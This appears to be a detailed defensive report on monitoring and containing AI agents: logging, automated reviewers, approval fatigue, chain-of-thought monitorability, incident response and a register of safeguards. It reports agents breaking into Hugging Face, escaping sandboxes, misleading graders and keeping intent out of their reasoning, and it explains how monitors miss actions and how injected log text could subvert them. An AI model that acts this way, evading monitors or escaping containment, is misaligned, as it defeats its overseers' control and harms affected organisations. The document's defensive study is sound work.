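Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When security teams at large companies evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's actions. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the software out, so the software could detect only a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

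A company could install a sensor inside the virtual machine, but an agent with full rights there could disable it. A recorder at the machine's boundary is safer from the agent but captures only the files and network requests that cross it. Using both makes sense if the outer recorder raises an alarm when the inner sensor stops reporting.

Monitoring can also fail when it covers all activity. In the IBM tests, the existing systems missed malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues compare an agent used this way to an insider whom someone else controls. If every log entry names the agent, the company can at least apply stricter rules to agents than to the service they run on.

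Anthropic describes a harder case, in which a prompt injection in a tool's output makes an agent send data out. The log then shows only a successful, authorised call, and Anthropic says no sign of the attack remains. That is true if the log records only calls, but if the company running the agent also stores the model's input, as the table above recommends, the malicious text is still there. An investigator would need a reason to search for it, so the theft may go unnoticed even though the record would help to explain it.

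### Records that other agents read

Stored input can be dangerous because it preserves working attacks, which other agents may then read. This could have happened with the prompt on Anthropic's Slack, and the company now regards investigation tools as possible targets for attackers. Any AI model that searches a log is also a possible target, since it might comply with an entry containing the sentence "report that this run was normal".

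The company can limit the damage by giving the searching model no tools, network access or credentials. The model could still be fooled into making a false report, so fixed code should also run simple text searches. A unique marker in each stored attack, like the one Anthropic used, helps staff notice if another agent picks up that attack.

Logs also collect secrets, such as a password that a failed program printed in an error message. The recorder can replace known passwords and keys with labels before it stores an entry. A label such as "deployment key 3" shows an investigator which key the agent used without revealing the key to anyone who steals the log.

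### Searching old records again

A search can only find misbehaviour that somebody thought to look for, but a company that keeps its logs can search them again. In July, Anthropic searched its old test runs and found a break-in from April, which it would have missed if it had deleted its logs after 60 days.

Old records become more useful as models improve, because a stronger model can recognise patterns that an earlier one missed and read records that no team of people would have time for. The search may still be expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in AI model credits on their investigation at OpenAI. They began reading the July transcripts at the end of that month, and OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set in mid-August because they had pointed out gaps in the first.

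When a company discovers a new kind of misbehaviour, it can use its old records to find out when the misbehaviour began, which model versions did it and whom it affected. This works only if the company recorded the versions and inputs, even if they seemed unimportant at the time.

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave an agent's inputs out of the log. At 10 KB per entry, a million actions a day produce about 3.7 TB a year, which fits on one hard drive. Inputs can be much longer than that, but agents read the same files repeatedly, so the company can store each text once and refer to it in log entries by its hash.

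Keeping records for years creates a security risk, because thieves can wait for better tools too. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. A company should therefore keep the full entries in as few places as safe recovery allows and spread only the roots more widely, since a root reveals almost nothing about its entries. It should also keep the decryption keys and a description of the log format for as long as it keeps the log, so investigators can still read the entries when they have a new reason to search them.

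## Reviewing actions and stopping them in time

A company can have a complete record of what an agent did and still not know that anything went wrong. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster by mistake. A monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither reached the researchers who read its reports, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A second filter, meant to remove false alarms, probably dropped them because it focused on more serious threats. A record can prevent harm only if a reviewer works out what the action does while there is still time to stop or undo it.

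### Rules, models and people

Three kinds of reviewer can make that judgement.

| Reviewer | What it catches best | Speed | Effect of more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Actions that somebody described in advance | Milliseconds | Lists of forbidden commands weaken, while short lists of permitted ones hold up better |
| Another model | Actions that don't fit the user's request | Seconds | The company must retest or replace it |
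| A person | Plans that conflict with what the company wants | Minutes, or hours at night | The work gets longer and harder to follow, but the person's skill hardly changes |

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with review by a second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The second model checks the remaining actions before they run. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

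The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and text that an outsider planted in a file doesn't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also lacks useful context. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

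### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode, Claude Code relied on users to approve commands, and they approved about 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a harmful command.

A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

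Adding a human to the automated reviewer would have helped very little. The testers stopped only six commands that the model allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. However, the testers weren't protecting their own projects, and an engineer who was might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the automated reviewer, which lets its agents work longer without interruption.

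People review requests better when they can judge what they are being asked. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. A company can therefore ask a person to approve the plan and leave most of the individual commands to rules and a model.

An agent can also ask for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, which would reduce 60 requests in a session to about 10. The user would then never reach the later requests, where the testers did worst, though the testers also did poorly on the early ones.

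Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. To supervise this way, they have to notice when the agent goes off course, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

### What the automated reviewer misses

Anthropic's automated reviewer catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It also blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 real commands, but the 83% figure comes from only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

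In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A more skilled reviewer may not solve this problem, because the user may not have said enough for anyone to know what they wanted.

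In another test, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The safety firm Apollo Research also attacked the reviewer, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. These figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't show how the reviewer's performance on real overeager actions has changed.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with its study of tired testers, because setting aside half an hour to review one change is different from answering a fiftieth request.

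A reviewer also misses actions that it never receives. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Those filters judge conversations, but a company could make the same mistake with agents' actions. To find such gaps, it can compare the number of actions run with the number reviewed and investigate any difference that the rules don't explain.

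### A million actions a day

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who have to investigate them. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of these are harmful. With Anthropic's rounded error rates, the result would be:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | About 4,000 |
| Allowed | 17 | About 995,900 |

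About 4,083 actions a day would raise an alarm, and only 83 of those alarms, or 2%, would be real. If a person spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 340 hours a day, or 43 people on eight-hour shifts. Seeing mostly false alarms, the reviewers would probably become as inattentive as the users who approve commands all day.

Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning the blocked action to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue. A false alarm then leads to one retry, and people see only the cases where the agent is blocked repeatedly.

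The company could instead make the reviewer more selective, but the reviewer would then miss more of the actions it should block. In Claude Code, a quick first check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

Anthropic's separate monitor for internal use, which reads records after the actions have run, has an even narrower filter. The first stage flags about 1% of the traffic and the second discards 95% of those flags, leaving about 500 of every million records. Researchers read about 50 records a week. The filter makes that workload possible, but it also screened out the two mass deletions.

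The more often an agent attempts a harmful action, the more likely a reviewer is to miss at least one attempt, but also to catch at least one. Suppose an agent tries three times, and the reviewer misses each attempt independently with a probability of 17%. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, while the chance that the reviewer catches at least one is 1 − 0.17³, or 99.5%. Investigating the first catch therefore has a good chance of revealing the agent's behaviour, even if the reviewer can't prevent all of the harm. In practice, a reviewer that misses one attempt may miss similar ones for the same reason, which makes the 99.5% figure too optimistic.

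### When the agent is more skilled than its reviewer

Review depends more than the other measures on the reviewer's skill relative to the agent's, because a reviewer has to work out what an action will do. A sandbox can block a write to a forbidden file whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD's code that people working on it had missed for 27 years. If an agent deliberately put a similar flaw into the software company's repository, a colleague who read the change would probably approve it.

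In April 2026, Anthropic's internal monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, although the agents they watched already included the much stronger Mythos Preview. The company thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of its sandboxes or blocking reviewers. It also knew of weaknesses in the monitor that reads records afterwards, but thought the model was unlikely to exploit them without being told about them. Anthropic acknowledged that these protections relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". They therefore depend on the attacker not knowing something that a later model may work out.

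A company can upgrade the reviewer with each model generation. A developer can use its new model as a reviewer before anyone else has access to it. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same things, and if the model has learned an unwanted aim, both copies may have it. Using another developer's model as the reviewer reduces this overlap, provided that model is skilled enough. Each upgrade also requires new tests, because a stronger reviewer may interpret the same instructions differently.

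Better information can also compensate for a reviewer's lower skill. Anthropic improved its reviewer against Apollo's attacks mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A company can keep some of this information from the agent. For example, it might plant a fake credential that no legitimate task requires and identify it only to the reviewer. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems. A more capable agent may learn to recognise such tripwires, so companies need to replace them regularly.

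Some actions can be judged by their effects alone. Anthropic automatically tests that new infrastructure code hasn't allowed two machines to communicate when they shouldn't. The test sends traffic between the machines and doesn't involve analyzing the code, so cleverer code doesn't make the test harder. A company can also count how many records an agent deletes and pause the agent at a limit. This works only for effects that somebody thought to measure and that appear soon enough. A hidden flaw in a program may have no visible effect until an attacker uses it.

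### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's chain of thought can reveal a purpose that its actions don't. During OpenAI's July tests, some agents tried to mislead the software that graded them and wrote about it openly in their reasoning. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from millions of runs to find when this behaviour began.

A model's chain of thought may leave out what matters. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, helped write a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

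The evidence became weaker with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from such tests, and it found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. Even so, the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

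Anthropic noticed a change in the same direction in April, when it judged Mythos Preview more reliable than earlier models at keeping things out of its written reasoning.

OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, the drop is hard to interpret, because a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags.

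OpenAI responded in August by setting a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools, and in September it extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. Under the August plan, the monitors read actions as well as reasoning, so part of the system could remain useful if the reasoning became uninformative. But wider coverage can't recover information that a model never writes down, and OpenAI sees a need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

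Changes in how developers build models could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so do more of their work without producing text. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring. A commentary on the system card, *Astra is hard to monitor*, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what developers now rely on it for.

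A company should be willing to stop an agent because of its written reasoning, but shouldn't loosen the limits on its actions because that reasoning looks innocent. If an agent writes that it plans to hide an error, for example, someone should pause the run. Claude Code's reviewer already works this way, since it never reads the agent's reasoning and can block a harmful command even when the agent conceals its purpose.

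### From an alert to a stopped run

The time between noticing a warning sign and understanding it is a good measure of how badly a review system has failed. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team had noticed the message board around 26 May, about 55 days earlier, and the security alert had come on 27 June, 23 days earlier.

More records would not have shortened it much, because the responders in June already knew which test was causing the suspicious traffic. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

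Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, without yet knowing who was behind it. It only had to recognise that an intruder was inside its systems. Responders can often stop an agent with equally limited knowledge and investigate afterwards.

OpenAI's new procedure moves in this direction:

1. When a monitor detects worrying activity, it should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
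2. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment.
3. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody responds.

Under the third step of the new procedure, responders would need proof that an alert was false to let a test continue. In June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company should count an alert as false only if the activity didn't happen or somebody had explicitly authorised it. Otherwise, a responder could dismiss an alert like the one in June, which correctly reported a scan of the internal network, as normal for a cybersecurity test.

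An hour may also be too long. The attackers at Hugging Face took nearly three actions a minute, or almost 180 an hour. For actions that cause damage quickly, software should pause the agent first and then call a person to decide whether it may continue. The company can't do this for every alarm when 98% are false, so it needs a short list of serious events that trigger a pause, such as an agent gaining administrator rights.

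Whoever is on call must have written authority to stop a run without permission from the team that owns it. That team may lose days of work, so it will have good reasons to wait. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also developing a tool to stop tests by type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to search for each run. A complete inventory of running models is just as important. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the model family involved in the attack were shut down, but they later found another version and stopped it on 29 July.

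### What can be undone

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists agents' downloads of four private code repositories among the damage. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it couldn't undo those downloads.

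When to review an action depends on whether it can be undone. Anthropic considers after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. The software company could review its coding agent's file edits after they are made, since its repository keeps every old version. But the company should require approval before the agent sends customer data to a partner or deletes the only copy of a backup.

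The company can also make more actions reversible. It can keep deleted files for a week, hold outgoing messages for an hour, or release new software to a few users before everyone gets it. The delay has to be longer than the review takes, including at weekends, and the agent must not have permission to shorten it. A more capable agent may find more ways to cause damage, but it still can't permanently delete a file before the week is up if the storage system enforces the delay.

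### Replacing the reviewer and keeping the rest

When a new model generation arrives, a company may have to replace the reviewing model, its instructions and its thresholds, but it can keep the points at which software pauses an action and waits for a decision. If every command already passes through such a point, an engineer can connect a better reviewer without rebuilding the agent's environment.

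Labelled cases also carry over. Each one records an action, the information available at the time and a judgement of whether the company should have allowed it. Collecting them is slow because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and somebody has to notice. With 500 cases instead of 52, the uncertainty range around a measured miss rate of 17% would narrow to roughly 14–20%. The company should test every new reviewer on the old cases, add cases from the newest agents' mistakes, and keep some cases hidden from the engineers who tune the reviewer.

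Drills test the people and the procedure as well as the model. Anthropic inserted five records from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the second stage of its monitor surfaced four of them. A fuller drill would continue until somebody stopped the run. The organisers could have a test agent take a harmless action that looks serious, at three on a Sunday morning, and record when the alert appears, when a person understands it and when the agent stops. If the responder understands the alert in ten minutes but needs two hours to find a manager who can approve the stop, the company needs to change who has that authority, because a better reviewer would not shorten the delay.

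## Deciding what to build, keep and replace as models change

A company that replaces its reviewing model with each generation also has to decide what to do about its sandbox, permissions, egress limits and logs. These can stop working at different times and for different reasons, so somebody needs to keep a list of them and test each one.

### A register of measures

The list can be a spreadsheet, and the procedure has four steps:

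1. Write down each measure's claim in the form "X cannot happen unless Y", what it assumes about the attacker, and the evidence for that assumption.
2. Choose the test result that would void the assumption, and name the person who has to act on it.
3. Repeat the tests before anyone uses a stronger model, including the company's own staff.
4. Keep the measure, strengthen it or retire it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have begun to explore structured records of this kind and ways to estimate the risk that remains once all their safeguards are in place.

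The second step borrows from if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form in which a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how soon X will arrive. They should settle it before they see any results, because a team that has waited months for a new model has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result.

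Whoever makes a promise like this can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always allowed revisions, and version 3 dropped some earlier requirements. A company can guard against changes made for convenience by requiring approval from someone outside the team that wants the new model.

For the software company's coding agent, the register might look like this (all the test results are invented):

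| Measure | Claim | Evidence with the current model | Result that voids the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small virtual machine | The agent cannot reach the host unless the hypervisor has a flaw it can exploit | No escape in 200 attempts | One escape, by any model |
| No deployment key within reach | The agent cannot change live systems unless some path leads to the key | No path in the graph of systems, and test requests fail | A new path, or a test request that succeeds |
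| Download-only package proxy | The agent cannot send out the 1 GB customer database unless the proxy passes data it should refuse | Only a 32-byte marker got out | The 1 GB test file arrives |
| Log on a separate machine | The agent cannot hide a change to the code unless it bypasses the recorder or alters the log | The log matches the code host's records | One unexplained difference |
| List of forbidden commands | The agent cannot delete shared files unless it finds a command that is not on the list | The list stopped 95 of 100 attempts | It stops fewer than 80 |

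A stronger model then becomes available, and the company repeats the tests:

| Measure | Result with the new model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small virtual machine | One escape, through a simulated device | Strengthen: remove the device and repeat all 200 attempts |
| No deployment key within reach | No new path, and test requests fail | Keep |
| Download-only package proxy | The marker arrives but the 1 GB file does not | Keep, but only to protect large data |
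| Log on a separate machine | No unexplained difference | Keep |
| List of forbidden commands | The list stops 35 of 100 attempts | Retire, and make the shared files read-only |

The company keeps using the old model until the changed virtual machine passes. It has to repeat the whole test because the new model may find a second flaw. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service, agents found another flaw within about a day.

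Even 200 attempts without an escape don't rule out a low escape rate. A model that escaped in 1.5% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of no escapes in 200 (0.985²⁰⁰). To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape. It therefore also needs other evidence, such as how much code enforces the boundary and how other people's attacks on the same hypervisor have gone.

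Retiring the command list means nobody may count it as protection any more. The company could leave it running, since it costs almost nothing to run and may still catch accidents. But if the register still listed it as a working barrier, an engineer might give the agent access to more files because of it.

### When to retest

A company should retest when it adopts a new model, changes its network or grants a new permission, when another organisation reports a relevant incident, and otherwise every three months. Outsiders may use newer models than the company does, so an old coding agent still has to withstand attacks that a new model helped to write. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by about 56% in three months.

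Some replacements take months to build, so engineers need to start before the old measure fails. Suppose they expect it to fail when models reach a time horizon of H, the replacement takes L months, and the horizon doubles every d months. They should start when the horizon reaches

H ÷ 2^(L/d)

If H is 8 hours, L is 5 months and d is 4.7 months, the formula gives about 3.8 hours. But H is a guess, and AISI's specialists guessed wrong about Zero Energy. The formula can help schedule the work, but only a retest can show whether the old measure still works.

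A test used to decide whether a security assumption still holds should measure something close to that assumption. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. It favours thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator might use perplexity to tell that a model is stronger, but an engineer who wants to know whether a virtual machine will contain that model should have the model try to escape.

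At least one developer has already tightened security because of a capability result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI already required monitoring of training and evaluations that involved tools, and it then extended that requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

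Retests have to come before internal use because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally when the July incident happened. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal deployment only in some cases. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

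The retest is risky because nobody yet knows whether the sandbox can contain the new model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration before trying to escape, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. It also asks them to run the test without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic follows the same practices internally.

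A model that fails to escape its sandbox in a test may still be able to escape. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that work even when a model can detect a test and may perform below its ability. Until such evaluations exist, the company should also run checks that don't depend on the model's performance, such as listing every service that the sandbox can reach.

### What a measure is worth after three generations

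If a measure keeps a fraction r of its worth in each new model generation, it has rᵏ left after k generations. Suppose two measures each prevent $100,000 of expected damage with today's models, and one keeps 90% of its worth per generation while the other keeps 40%:

| Generation | Keeps 90% | Keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | $81,000 | $16,000 |
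| Third | $73,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $344,000 | $162,000 |

After three generations, the first measure keeps 73% of its value and the second keeps 6%, but most of the difference comes late. Over the whole period, the second measure prevents 47% as much damage as the first, so it is the better buy if it costs less than 47% as much, including upkeep.

Timing can also favour the short-lived measure. A team might install it this week, while the longer-lasting one prevents nothing until it is built, which may take a whole model generation. In that case the company may want both, but it shouldn't pay more than about $100,000 for the short-lived measure, because the two overlap once the longer-lasting one is ready.

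Anthropic used a stopgap of this kind after the July incidents. While its cybersecurity evaluations were on hold, it built a classifier that recognises when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Internal evaluations were running again by the end of August. The classifier has to recognise an escape attempt to block it, so it will probably work less well against more inventive models, and some of Anthropic's training environments were already waiting for an updated version. Building it was still reasonable, because otherwise the evaluations would have stayed on hold until engineers had finished hardening every sandbox.

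Other short-lived measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $1 million a month on running its models would pay about $200,000 a month to monitor them. A temporary measure this expensive should have an end date in the register, or the company may keep paying for it long after the gap has closed.

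The retention figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them for real products. They also don't show that friction and hard barriers weaken differently. Friction may lose 10% of its effect with each generation, but a hard barrier usually stays fully effective until somebody finds a flaw, then loses nearly all its effect. For a hard barrier, 73% is better read as the chance that it still holds after three generations. With two such barriers whose flaws are independent, a company has a 93% chance that at least one still holds.

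### What survives a change of product

When a product fails or its maker withdraws it, a company can keep more of its investment if it has separated the parts that depend on the model from the rest. OpenAI made this separation in Control Room, a system it launched in November to stop AI workloads. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task gets its own identifier. Before a model answers, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room. During frontier training, a second model monitors the work and can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds.

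OpenAI will have to replace the monitoring model as other models improve, but it can keep the identifiers and the permission check. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request until the service returns, so an attacker gains nothing by crashing it. The claim would be that a model cannot continue for more than 35 seconds after a stop order unless it runs outside Control Room, and OpenAI continuously searches for models that do. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the model, and on 19 July responders took five and a half hours to decide. A faster switch would not have shortened that time.

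Identity schemes can last for a similar reason. If each agent has its own identity and every service checks it, the company can change the model behind that identity without rewriting the permissions or the log format.

Test suites also last, but they must be able to expand. Anthropic began checking its training environments with a handful of classifiers, and by 2026 it was reviewing every environment automatically. That spring its teams were producing environments faster than its tools and staff could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it went back into training. Some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a company should also check whether its staff act on the warnings.

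People also carry over what they have learned. In the spring, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. An engineer who has spent two months removing unneeded accounts will probably ask better questions when the next product needs an account. Most of that knowledge isn't written down, so a company loses it if those engineers leave together.

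### Shared standards and government guidance

With common standards, each company doesn't have to invent its own identity scheme and tests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers. Its main report is a research agenda, and a companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility (people can stop an agent while it works).

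Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind the ten principles varies widely. Some have mature tools that work together, while securing multi-agent systems and agent supply chains remains a research problem. A company could therefore write least privilege into its contracts now, but it should treat a promise of "multi-agent stability" with caution. The consensus is not binding. According to its summary, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers need stronger incentives to use them.

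For matters beyond containment, Anthropic refers readers to a NIST project on the identity and authorization of AI agents. It also refers them to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its American and British counterparts. NIST has also proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. A company can use these documents to find measures missing from its register. It still has to supply the claims and test results itself, because general guidance can't establish whether a particular proxy will hold against next year's model.

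Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September Nvidia released an open-source platform intended to keep agents from breaking out of sandboxes. Shared code could attract more testing than any one company's custom tools, but attackers have had only a few months to try this platform.

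### Developers' plans since April 2026

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It also gave less weight than before to the good record of its earlier models, because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in capability than previous releases. The evidence in a security register likewise becomes less reliable as models change, and a large step in capability should reduce confidence in it more than a small one.

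Anthropic's security team began a company-wide hardening effort in early April. The company set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and retired some shared internal services. Most of these changes are hard barriers. By early summer most teams had met their targets, but the work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The three break-ins disclosed in July took place in those evaluations. A register therefore has to include every place where a company's models run, even if another organisation owns the machines.

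On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough to develop or deploy.

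The proposal includes several measures that would fit in a register. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage and having versions of the model saved during training attack the sandbox. It also recommends that testers attack every service the model could access, which would have covered the package service. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would approve a run, and staff would record their dissent in advance. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

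thezvi would also count an attempted break-out as an incident even when a barrier stops it. A company can apply this to its own register. If an agent tried a blocked route 50 times last month, the barrier worked, but the company has learned that its protection against that agent depends on it.

OpenAI published the proposal while its September training pause was still in force. It resumed training after 11 days, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that its strongest models had attacked the new containment and found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Engineers had designed that containment with the July incident in mind, so these findings support testing with the strongest available model. By November, according to The Insider, every task in which a model acted as an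 agent needed an approved safety justification.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies' own accounts. The accounts describe what the companies spent and changed, which is easier to establish than whether the changes will still work against the next generation of models.

### Whether security takes people away from alignment research

Alignment research aims to make models behave as people intend. If models reliably did so, much of the containment would be unnecessary, and some critics fear that money and skilled people are going to containment instead of alignment. Anthropic gave them some evidence when it wrote that its April effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary, and that researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. It also acknowledged that containment and monitoring don't address why a model took a dangerous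 action.

However, the roughly 150 engineers it moved came from product teams, so most had not been doing alignment research. The researchers it mentions came from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the company continued its alignment work meanwhile. At OpenAI, a significant number of workloads were still on hold in August, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments, but safety and alignment work went first. Alignment researchers need those environments too, because they must run models whose behaviour nobody yet trusts.

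The two kinds of work also reduce different parts of the same risk. In its April report, Anthropic separately assessed how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. If the chance of an attempt is 2% and the chance of success is 50% (invented figures), the risk is 1%, and halving either number halves the risk. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that use scarce research staff or a fifth of the computing power, and weak against deleting an unneeded credential, which an ordinary engineer can do in an afternoon.

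### False assurance

Managers may take a register full of passed tests as proof that a system is safe, even if the tests were too easy. Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that developers had set quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification, and that the limits of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, undermine the validity of safety assessments. Events in 2026 support this argument. Anthropic found that its evaluations had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and OpenAI drew a similar lesson about sandboxing from the Hugging Face incident.

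A written claim can reduce this danger because readers can see what would prove it wrong. They are more likely to trust "the sandbox passed" than "no escape in 200 attempts by last spring's model". But the people who write the claims may still choose easy tests, so someone else should choose some of the tests.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months. One claim it will test is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards.

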